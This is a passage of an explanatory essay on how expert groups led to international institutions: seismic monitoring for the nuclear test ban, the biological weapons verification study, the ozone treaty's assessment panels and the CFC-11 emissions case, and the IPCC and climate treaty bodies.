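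The group could also test its system easily, because earthquakes happen every day and the tests needed no nuclear explosions or military secrets. National research institutes, which wanted better earthquake data for their own reasons, supplied most of the equipment and staff. The membership was stable too. In twenty years the group had only two chairmen, both Swedish, and one scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal of NORSAR. Console recalls that an American member, Donald Springer, invited all the experts to a reception at his hotel once every session.

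The group also avoided the question that had caused the most trouble in 1958. After fifteen years of work, it acknowledged in its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic signal, though this was "of crucial importance" to governments checking for violations. It had concentrated on collecting signals and locating the events behind them. This probably helped to prevent disputes among its members, but it left governments to decide for themselves whether an event was a bomb.

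### Three global tests

The group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I consisted of brief measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength. Level II consisted mainly of the recorded waveforms, which took up far more space. In the first trials in 1978, analysts read the measurements off paper records by eye and sent them by telex over the network that weather services used. The group later ran three much larger tests.

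| Test | Dates | Data | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Level I, mostly over the weather services' network | Up to four experimental centres |
| Second | April to June 1991 | Levels I and II, with satellite and other fast links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | Seismic data, later joined by data from other kinds of sensor | One prototype centre near Washington |

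In 1987 the group agreed to hold the second test, but preparing it took four years. During the test, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. More than a hundred people worked at the national data centres, which sent about 500 megabytes in total. Console puts today's data flow at 36 gigabytes a day.

Much of the system worked, but the group openly described the failures in its report to the conference. About a fifth of the 65,000 signal detections arrived after the deadline, and the centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. Analysts could not match over half of the detections to any event. The final bulletins, due after seven days, were usually a day or two late, and a few were at least fifteen days late. Around half the stations were in or near Europe, and few were in Africa or South America, so the network recorded a great many European quarry blasts.

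The four centres also disagreed, even though they worked from the same data and compared their results every day. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had appeared on all four centres' lists. Under a treaty, a government accused of testing could have cited whichever list suited it.

For the third test, the group replaced the four centres with one. It also designed a network of about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations, where previously it had relied on whatever stations countries could offer. The evaluators understood the system but did not operate it. In January 1996, a year after the full test began, Ringdal presented the results in NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT*. By then 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. The system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system, and one centre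 had done so for a full year.

Ringdal also listed the remaining problems. Finding participants had been slower and harder than expected, and many countries had joined only with another country's money or technical help. Coverage was uneven, some communication links were inadequate, and the group still had to develop ways to prove that nobody had tampered with the data. The network also needed considerable calibration before it could locate events to within the required area of 1,000 square kilometres on all the continents.

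### How the experiment became an organisation

The negotiations came about because the end of the Cold War gave governments a chance to agree on a ban, not because of the experts' work. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna call this a window of political opportunity in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, and the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996.

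When the talks began, the seismic part of the system was largely ready. In March 1994 the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (1994) gave the negotiating committee a report on seismic monitoring and its plans for the third test. Members of the group also advised their countries' negotiators. The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System to collect the data and an International Data Centre to analyse it, much as the group had proposed. By January 1996 most of the primary seismic stations that negotiators had proposed for the treaty were taking part in the group's test.

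The treaty also provides for stations that detect underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. No comparable group developed these networks, though their designers modelled them on the seismic one.

The Conference on Disarmament adopts treaties only by consensus, which the talks had not reached when they ended in August 1996. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The vote was 158 to 3, with five abstentions.

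Governments then set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system before the treaty came into force. The prototype centre in the United States kept running until February 2000 so that the Commission could take over a working operation. By then it had collected data from more than 200 facilities of all four kinds, and its bulletins had listed 99,212 events. Its software went to Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002.

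According to Console, many members of the expert group joined the Commission's technical staff or became delegates to its working group on verification. Ringdal was a task leader in that working group from 1997 to 2016. The prototype centre had also trained analysts and engineers from many countries, some of whom later worked for the Commission.

The group therefore meets the criteria for a forerunner better than any other body in the nuclear field. It existed long before governments decided to create the organisation, negotiators used its results, and the organisation took over the group's methods, software and staff. Most of the detailed accounts come from former members, who have reason to think well of their own work, but station lists and software releases are harder to embellish than claims of influence.

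It is less certain whether the organisation would have existed without the seismic experts. Governments that wanted a comprehensive ban would have needed some way of checking it, and they were willing to include three other networks whose technologies had undergone much less preparation. But the negotiations lasted less than three years, while the second seismic test alone took four years to prepare. Without the group, governments would probably have had to accept a vaguer treaty or wait much longer for a working system.

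### An agency whose treaty is not in force

The full monitoring system will have 337 facilities. Ringdal and colleagues report that the Commission had certified 303 of them by late 2021. The network detected the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. None of these three countries has signed the treaty, which shows that the network can monitor states that never agreed to the test ban.

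The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first and several have not. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026). But the United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear-armed countries that refuse to ratify (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. President Trump has accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which they deny.

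The Commission can build stations, collect and analyse their data, and send the results to the states that have signed. It can also train inspectors and hold practice inspections, but it cannot send inspectors to investigate a suspected test until the treaty comes into force. Until then the treaty does not oblige any government to supply data, so the network depends on the consent of the countries that host its stations. It also depends on their money, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) describes funding problems that threaten the monitoring.

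Even with the treaty in force, the organisation's staff would not decide whether a country had broken it. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the IAEA, whose secretariat does make such assessments. Under the test ban treaty, member states must draw their own conclusions from the shared data and any intelligence they have. NORSAR does this for the Norwegian government and gives it details about suspicious events that the Commission's staff have no mandate to provide. This division follows from the expert group's decision to concentrate on collecting signals. It also makes the organisation more acceptable to governments that would not let an international official accuse them of cheating.

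The Commission is an operating agency with limited powers. It collects and reports data but cannot yet inspect or punish anyone. The expert group designed the part of the Commission's work that governments were most willing to start early.

### The biological weapons experts

Scientists did the groundwork for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, but governments then declined to build on it. The convention, agreed in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but includes no verification system. After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, many members wanted to negotiate one. The United States doubted that anyone could verify the convention, and accepted a purely technical study as a compromise.

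The members set up a group of government experts called VEREX, short for "verification experts", which held four two-week sessions between March 1992 and September 1993. VEREX's *Report* (1993) lists 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications and watching sites by satellite to interviewing staff, taking samples and keeping monitors permanently at a facility. The group compared them on matters such as cost, the quality of the information they would yield and the risk to commercial secrets. It also examined five combinations of measures.

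The experts agreed that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying with the convention. Some combinations of measures would work better, but others might add to the problems. The group cautiously concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention. It did not recommend a particular system because its mandate did not extend that far.

This was enough to start negotiations. US policy had become more favourable after Bill Clinton's election in 1992, and a special conference in 1994 set up a negotiating group based on the VEREX findings. SIPRI's *Chemical and Biological Arms Control* notes that the group's original task was to develop the VEREX measures further and explore a possible legally binding agreement. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who had chaired VEREX, later chaired the negotiations.

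The group met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes a draft that still had more than a thousand passages in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. Tóth proposed a compromise text in 2001. The United States rejected it that July, arguing it would be ineffective. The US government also wanted to protect information about its biological defences, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared inspectors would expose their trade secrets.

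The negotiations then collapsed. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the last session ended in the early hours of 18 August without even an agreed report. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended the meeting.

The United States' rejection set off the collapse, but it was not solely to blame. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the negotiations as diplomats, write that other major powers shared some of its concerns. Most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of increasing "confidence" in compliance. Many of the same governments still criticised the United States for its decision.

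Verifying the Biological Weapons Convention was also a harder scientific problem than detecting nuclear tests. Instruments can record the waves from a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. But a laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria may be making a vaccine or a weapon, and the convention's prohibition depends partly on which, so inspectors would need to enter the building and judge the purpose of the work. Seismic monitoring requires much less from the countries being observed, and hardly anything from private companies.

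VEREX also had far less time and practical experience than the seismologists. It met for eight weeks in all. It could draw on two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a vaccine plant and another by Britain at a pharmaceutical plant, but these were national exercises. The three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. A long series of international trials might have persuaded more companies of this, or at least shown which measures were impractical before diplomats began arguing over them.

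More trials would probably not have saved the agreement, however, because the US government would still have wanted to keep its biological defence work secret. A country that rejects inspections for that reason may object more strongly to skilled inspectors. In 1996, by contrast, the United States supported the test ban treaty, and Clinton was the first head of state to sign it. Supporters could therefore bypass the lack of consensus in Geneva by holding a vote in New York. Clinton's signature did not commit the US Senate to ratify the treaty, but the Commission could begin work without ratification. The biological negotiators never reached an agreement that would have let a similar body start early.

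Revill and colleagues have proposed a new technical study, modeled on VEREX, to take account of advances such as better methods for tracing microbes to their source. They warn that even the best techniques will be of little use unless governments agree on when and how to use them.

A working group of the convention's members is again discussing compliance and verification, but CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group's ninth session, in August 2026, adopted only a brief procedural report. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that this leaves the group five days to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

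## The ozone layer: assessments tied to binding controls

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause cancer and harm crops. Since 1987 governments have protected it through the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and use. Expert panels regularly assess the science and the available technology, and governments can then tighten the limits for all members at once. National governments still do the licensing and inspecting, and the ozone assessments have not led to an international organisation with its own monitoring network, as the seismologists' work in Geneva did.

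### From a research committee to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up into the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) took up the question the following year. In March 1977 a meeting of experts in Washington adopted an international research programme, UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. That May, UNEP's governing council created the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to review the work.

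The committee compared research plans and results but had no power to limit CFCs. Eleven governments attended its third session, in Paris in November 1979. UNEP recorded that the Chemical Manufacturers Association also attended, which gave industry a place in the discussion of the evidence. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that now serves the ozone treaties, describes progress in this period as slow.

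Governments began negotiating in the early 1980s and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. They agreed to cooperate on research, monitoring and information exchange, but set no limits on CFCs. The preamble, reproduced in DIPublico's *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, cites UNEP's plan of action, so the treaty reflects the early scientific programme.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. Benedick (2005), the former chief US negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their computers automatically rejected such low readings. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, corrects this popular story. It blames poor communication between separate groups of researchers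 and argues that someone else would soon have found the hole.

In 1984 NASA and another US agency had already begun a much larger assessment with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and European partners. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year and produced the three-volume *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, with nearly 1,100 pages of text. Negotiations on CFC limits began in late 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

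### Why governments agreed

Benedick calls science the "indispensable element" in this success and considers a shared body of data a prerequisite for the agreement. But his own testimony shows how much scientists still did not know in 1987. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrialised countries live. The models predicted that existing emission levels would cause no global loss for at least twenty more years. Most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

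Stronger evidence came six months after the signing. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific group, reported that ozone over populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined slightly but significantly between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says it reached a consensus on the decline but not on the causes. Either way, the report came too late to explain why governments signed the treaty.

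Grundmann puts more weight on events in the United States and rejects the idea that science simply drove policy. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s after scientists and the press had campaigned against them. American producers complained that the ban gave their European competitors an unfair advantage. In 1986 they began to reconsider their opposition to international controls, which would bind everyone, while European producers kept citing scientific uncertainty. Benedick's account of the European side supports this emphasis on commercial interests. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans once found a European Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

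The small number of producers also helped. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, so a deal that satisfied those companies and governments covered most of the supply.

The availability of substitutes explains less about the signing than people often suppose. Deodorant makers could switch to existing roll-ons and pump sprays, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and electronics. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article by the policy scholar Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two failed attempts to assess the alternatives. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50 per cent. Both studies reinforced the industry's position, and supporters of controls lacked the technical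 knowledge to rebut it. The chapter on industry's technical innovation in Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, covers 1987 to 1992, mostly after the signing.

American leadership therefore seems the best explanation for the timing and strictness of the 1987 treaty. Scientists played a large part in creating that leadership, but much of their influence came through American newspapers, shoppers and domestic law, years before the big international assessment. That assessment then made it harder for reluctant governments to dismiss the problem, and the ozone hole added urgency even though nobody could yet explain it. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked within the ozone treaties, credit scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation. Their list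 is sensible, but it does not separate what produced the agreement from what later made it work.

### How an assessment changes a limit

The negotiators expected the science to change, so they included a procedure for revising the treaty. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990 (quoted in Ozone Secretariat, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Before each review, panels of experts report on the evidence.

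The parties can then change the limits on chemicals already listed in the treaty by means of an "adjustment". The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* gives the original procedure:

1. The secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach a consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided that the countries in that majority account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals.
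3. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

National parliaments do not have to ratify an adjustment. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. The parties later changed the voting rule so that an adjustment needs majorities among both developing and industrialised countries.

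The limits on CFCs show how quickly scientific assessments can lead to changes in binding controls. The 1988 findings implied that the models behind the treaty had underestimated the danger. The atmosphere then contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, and scientists calculated that the Antarctic ozone loss would be permanent unless this fell to about two. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so halving emissions would still have let the concentration rise. The parties adjusted the limits in London in June 1990, after the expert panels reported in 1989, and again in Copenhagen in November 1992, after further reports in 1991.

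| Permitted CFC use, as a share of the 1986 level | Start date agreed in 1987 | Start date agreed in 1990 | Start date agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| 0%, apart from exemptions | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

These limits applied to industrialised countries, and developing countries had longer to comply. Within five years, the target changed from halving CFC use by 1998 to ending it by 1996.

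Political pressure, as well as the panels, influenced these dates. Early in 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a magazine article hostile to the controls, recounts that the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out and that President Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. The parties chose the same deadline in Copenhagen that November. The northern hole did not appear that year, so a premature alarm may have helped to set the date. But because of the regular reviews, the parties already had fresh assessments and a quick procedure when the pressure came.

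Some of the assessors' numbers go directly into the law. The treaty multiplies the weight of each chemical by its "ozone-depleting potential", a measure of how much ozone it destroys compared with the same weight of CFC-11. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. This revised scientific estimate reduced how much each tonne of methyl bromide counted towards a country's limit.

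Adding a new group of chemicals takes longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026).

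Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, calls the system "adaptive" because governments did not have to know at the outset everything required to protect the ozone layer. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that, if current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

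### Experts from the regulated industries

The engineers who knew most about replacing CFCs worked for the companies that used them. They had little reason to help regulators, which weakened the 1979 studies. The technology panel that began work in late 1988 had much more success with these engineers. Parson attributes this to governments having already agreed to halve CFC use. Companies needed alternatives, expected still tighter limits, and could learn more from a joint working group than from their own staff.

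The panel, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), divided its work by use, with separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. It chose members with overlapping expertise but different commercial interests, so that one company's engineer could challenge another's claims. It excluded experts from CFC manufacturers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them. The groups often found that countries could cut "further and faster" than people had believed, and Parson judges that these findings were usually accurate or slightly cautious. Members also took solutions back to their own industries, which made the next cuts easier.

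Governments adopted binding cuts before the successful assessment. Companies cooperated because the cuts were already in place, and their cooperation helped governments adopt stricter ones. Parson adds that when participants thought they could still block further controls, the panel attracted weaker experts and produced weaker reports. A technology panel set up before any regulation might therefore have much more trouble getting honest help from companies.

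### Who holds the powers

The parties divided the work of a regulator among several bodies and kept the main decisions for themselves.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Meeting of the Parties | Adjusts limits, grants exemptions, sets the Fund's budget and decides how to respond to breaches |
| Implementation Committee | Examines possible breaches and recommends a response |
| Multilateral Fund | Pays for developing countries to replace controlled chemicals |
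| National governments | Report data, license imports and exports, inspect companies and punish offenders |
| Assessment panels | Report on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and costs |

The Vienna Convention has its own conference of the parties, but the Montreal Protocol's Meeting of the Parties decides on limits. The Implementation Committee, a small group of government representatives, held its 76th meeting in Bangkok in July 2026 (Seychelles Nation's *Montreal Protocol meetings in Thailand*). The committee relies heavily on governments' reports about themselves. In 1994, for example, Russia gave notice of its own non-compliance.

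TEAP comes closest to an operational role when governments ask for exemptions. A government that wants to keep using methyl bromide on a crop, for instance, must argue that the use is critical. A TEAP committee checks whether farmers have a workable alternative and recommends an amount to allow. This work resembles that of a licensing office, but only the parties can grant the exemption.

The parties are also willing to disregard TEAP's funding advice. The panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to an earlier allAfrica report. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Governments have generally followed the panels more closely on technical feasibility than they did here on funding.

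### The CFC-11 emissions

Official reports omit production that a government does not know about or chooses to hide. By 2010 the ban on producing CFCs covered the whole world, and national figures showed no significant new production. In May 2018, however, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that global emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen. The team estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

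A year later, researchers traced much of the increase using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the winds. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, an article by team members in Dialogue Earth, said the results "strongly suggest a violation" of the Protocol. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reported that emissions from eastern China had risen to about 13,400 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the Chinese authorities also found evidence on the ground that manufacturers were using CFC-11 illegally.

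The measurements made it harder for China to treat the problem as minor. The authorities had shut two small plants, but Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China* reported that these could not have produced such large emissions. Montzka thought the new study left the government "less wiggle room" to say it had looked and found nothing. Other parties called for action, and China announced stricter enforcement and more inspections, which its own officials carried out because the Protocol has no international inspectors.

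Emissions then fell. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Western and colleagues (2021) concluded that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists reported the problem in time and China responded. They dated the drop in production to 2017 and 2018, so some of it may have preceded the first paper. Foam and other products in eastern China might still hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and it can leak out for years.

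The case shows that scientists can check compliance with a rule from outside a country's borders, but they were partly lucky that monitoring stations stood where they did. They could trace only about half of the increase to eastern China. The Protocol's scientific panel later concluded that regional monitoring was too sparse to locate such sources reliably. According to *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026), the parties responded by asking for a study of the gaps in 2021 and for possible station sites and costs in 2023. In 2024 they widened the mandate of a voluntary research fund so it could pay for monitoring.

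A discrepancy of similar size has persisted for years with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product when making a refrigerant. Based on what countries report about production and pollution controls, global emissions should be between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes a year, but estimates from atmospheric measurements were about 14,200 tonnes for 2023. In November 2026 the parties asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on matters such as how the stations would operate in host countries. They also reached no decision on better licensing or measures against illegal trade.

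## Climate: the IPCC and the treaties that followed

Since the IPCC first met in 1988, governments have adopted three climate treaties: the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. None of them created an agency that can limit greenhouse gas emissions around the world. But Kyoto and Paris set up smaller bodies with some operational powers, and part of their work depends on emissions-counting methods that the IPCC helped develop.

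### The advisory group that came first

In 1985 UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions organised a meeting of scientists in the Austrian town of Villach. The scientists concluded that the world could warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than ever before in human history. Most of them came from developed countries, and all spoke for themselves and not for their governments. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just seen governments adopt the Vienna Convention on ozone and wanted a similar treaty for the climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge action.

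In July 1986 the three organisations set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, each choosing two scientists. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes how badly they had designed it. The group had no defined list of questions, no budget and no duty to report to any government. One of its six members, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle". A private foundation eventually paid for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that scientists had no special qualification to decide how much warming was tolerable.

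Bolin later wrote in a history of climate science and politics that UNEP, WMO and the United States all doubted that the group had the necessary "status and composition". *Origin and Design* (2022), a book chapter on the panel's beginnings, quotes the passage. The American doubts mattered most, because the United States had the most experience with climate assessments and paid the largest share of the UN's costs.

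In 1986 officials from several US agencies discussed how to answer Tolba. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". The department had been running its own assessment, which competed with the Villach meetings for the same scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. All of them could accept an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science, so the United States proposed one.

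WMO's executive council asked for a climate assessment body in June 1987, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988 with Bolin as chair. Governments had therefore decided to create an assessment body before the workshops of late 1987 and the Toronto conference of June 1988, which a popular account wrongly credits with leading to the panel. The Toronto conference called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005.

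### Whether the panel was meant to gain time

Agrawala thinks the proposal let the Reagan administration "buy time" by studying the problem further. This was probably the White House's main reason for accepting it. But officials who wanted a treaty supported the same proposal because governments that had taken part in the assessment would be more willing to negotiate. Agrawala's account of these discussions relies heavily on an article co-written by Alan Hecht, an American official who helped design the panel, so it may overstate how deliberate the compromise was.

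The United States also wanted control. According to *Origin and Design*, an American official chaired the IPCC's working group on responses to climate change, and the United States reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic policies were working and that further action was not urgent. Agrawala adds that WMO and the United States reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated the ozone talks.

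If the panel was meant to delay a treaty, it did little to delay one. In 1985 no influential group of governments was pressing for a climate treaty, as one had for ozone, so there was no imminent agreement to postpone. Formal negotiations opened in February 1991, a little over two years after the panel's first session. The French diplomat Jean Ripert, who chaired them, told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. UNSCEAR's sponsors had similarly found that a committee meant to keep science separate from policy could not do so for long.

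### How the panel produces a report

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research itself. One working group covers the physical science of climate change, a second covers its effects and how to adapt to them, and a third covers ways to reduce emissions. Each group's report goes through the same main steps.

1. **Scoping.** Experts draft an outline, and governments approve it at a plenary session.
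2. **Author selection.** Governments and other organisations nominate experts. The panel's bureau, an elected group of scientists, chooses among them by expertise and also by region, gender, institution and discipline, as Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains. The panel does not pay its authors.
3. **Drafting.** The authors describe uncertainty in standard terms. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent.
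4. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. For the 1995 report on the effects of climate change, the first round alone involved 700 experts from 58 countries.
5. **Line-by-line approval.** Government delegates and authors go through the summary for policymakers together until no delegate objects to any sentence. Governments then accept the much longer underlying report as a whole.

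Many of these rules came after the first report. In 1990 each working group still organised its own review, and the group on responses, which consisted largely of lawyers and negotiators, had no review requirement for its chapters. The panel adopted formal rules in 1993, after the American fossil fuel industry began to take a close interest in its work. Lobbyists then found a loophole by submitting identical comments through individual experts, non-governmental organisations and the US government, which made a minority opinion look more common than it was.

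Authors could also ignore reviewers' comments. One chapter of the 1995 assessment valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones, and governments refused to approve the responsible working group's report in July 1995. Agrawala thinks closer supervision of how authors responded to reviewers could have prevented this.

Approval meetings are political because delegates can choose which true statements to emphasise. Small island states want strong language about risk, while oil exporters prefer to stress uncertainty. A British diplomat recalled that the 1990 session ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at each other at the front of the hall. The summaries are cautious and sometimes vague, but a government that has agreed to every sentence finds it hard to dismiss them later. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A* that the panel's rules also require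 its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy".

### Three reports and three treaties

At first the IPCC helped prepare for a treaty as well as assessing the science. The UN General Assembly asked it to suggest elements for a possible climate convention, and its working group on responses began to discuss them. UNEP and WMO hoped to turn this work into a treaty through a small group of experts, as Tolba had done for ozone. Brazil, Mexico and others distrusted a process with few participants from developing countries and considered climate change a question of development as well as science. They pressed the General Assembly to take over, and in 1990 it created a separate negotiating committee, leaving the IPCC to assess the science.

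**The 1990 report and the framework convention.** The report on physical science warned that without new policies the world would probably warm faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Agrawala writes that, by most accounts, this finding did much to bring about the convention. Bolin addressed every session of the negotiations, and the working group's early list of treaty elements saved the negotiators some work. Ripert said that governments would "definitely not" have reached an agreement without the IPCC. He had chaired one of its committees, so he was hardly neutral, but few people had seen both the panel and the negotiations so closely. Tolba had already proposed a treaty in 1985, but the panel seems to have persuaded governments to negotiate it seriously. The convention they signed in 1992 aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate and requires countries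 to report their emissions, but sets no binding limits on them.

The IPCC's 1995 report concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. The chief US negotiator, Tim Wirth, used it to argue that governments should stop debating the science and commit to a legally binding agreement. But the report cannot explain why the talks began, because governments had decided in Berlin in April 1995, months before it was finished, to negotiate emission targets for industrialised countries. The report probably made it easier for the United States to accept binding targets, which it did publicly in July 1996. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012.

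**The fifth report and the Paris Agreement.** Keating notes that analysts have credited the reports of 2013 and 2014 with informing the agreement's goal of holding warming "well below 2C" and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Again, both numbers were older than the reports. Governments had adopted the 2°C goal in 2010 and promised to consider changing it to 1.5°C, as small island states wanted. The fifth assessment provided much of the evidence for that review. The panel had not recommended either limit, and governments asked it for a special report on 1.5°C only when they adopted the agreement.

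In all three cases, governments had taken up the main idea before the report appeared. The reports helped them justify stronger commitments and made open denial of the problem more awkward. Agrawala, writing a few months before the Kyoto conference, judged that the panel had triggered and sustained concern about the climate but had much less effect on what governments did about it. The Paris goal fits that judgement quite well, because governments agreed on a temperature limit but not on who would make the necessary cuts.

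### The bodies that Kyoto and Paris created

The IPCC has not led to a regulator for emissions as a whole, but four bodies under the later treaties have had some of a regulator's powers.

| Body | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement branch of Kyoto's compliance committee | Rule that a country had missed its target or broken the reporting rules, and suspend it from carbon trading | Covered only industrialised countries with Kyoto targets |
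| Executive board of Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism | Approve methods, accredit auditors, register projects and issue carbon credits | Covered only projects in developing countries whose developers applied |
| Supervisory body for carbon credits under Paris | Set standards, register projects and issue credits | Covers only projects whose developers apply and whose host country agrees |
| Implementation and compliance committee under Paris | Ask why a country has not submitted a climate plan or a required report, and offer help | Cannot impose penalties or judge whether a plan is ambitious enough |

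Kyoto's enforcement branch had the most serious powers on paper. If a country emitted more than its target allowed, the branch could deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. This penalty had little force because a government could decide not to take a target for that period, and the branch never imposed it. Canada was going to miss its target by a wide margin and left the protocol in 2012, before the branch could rule on it. Several other countries declined to take targets for the second period, and the amendment that set those targets came into force only on the last day of 2020, when the period ended.

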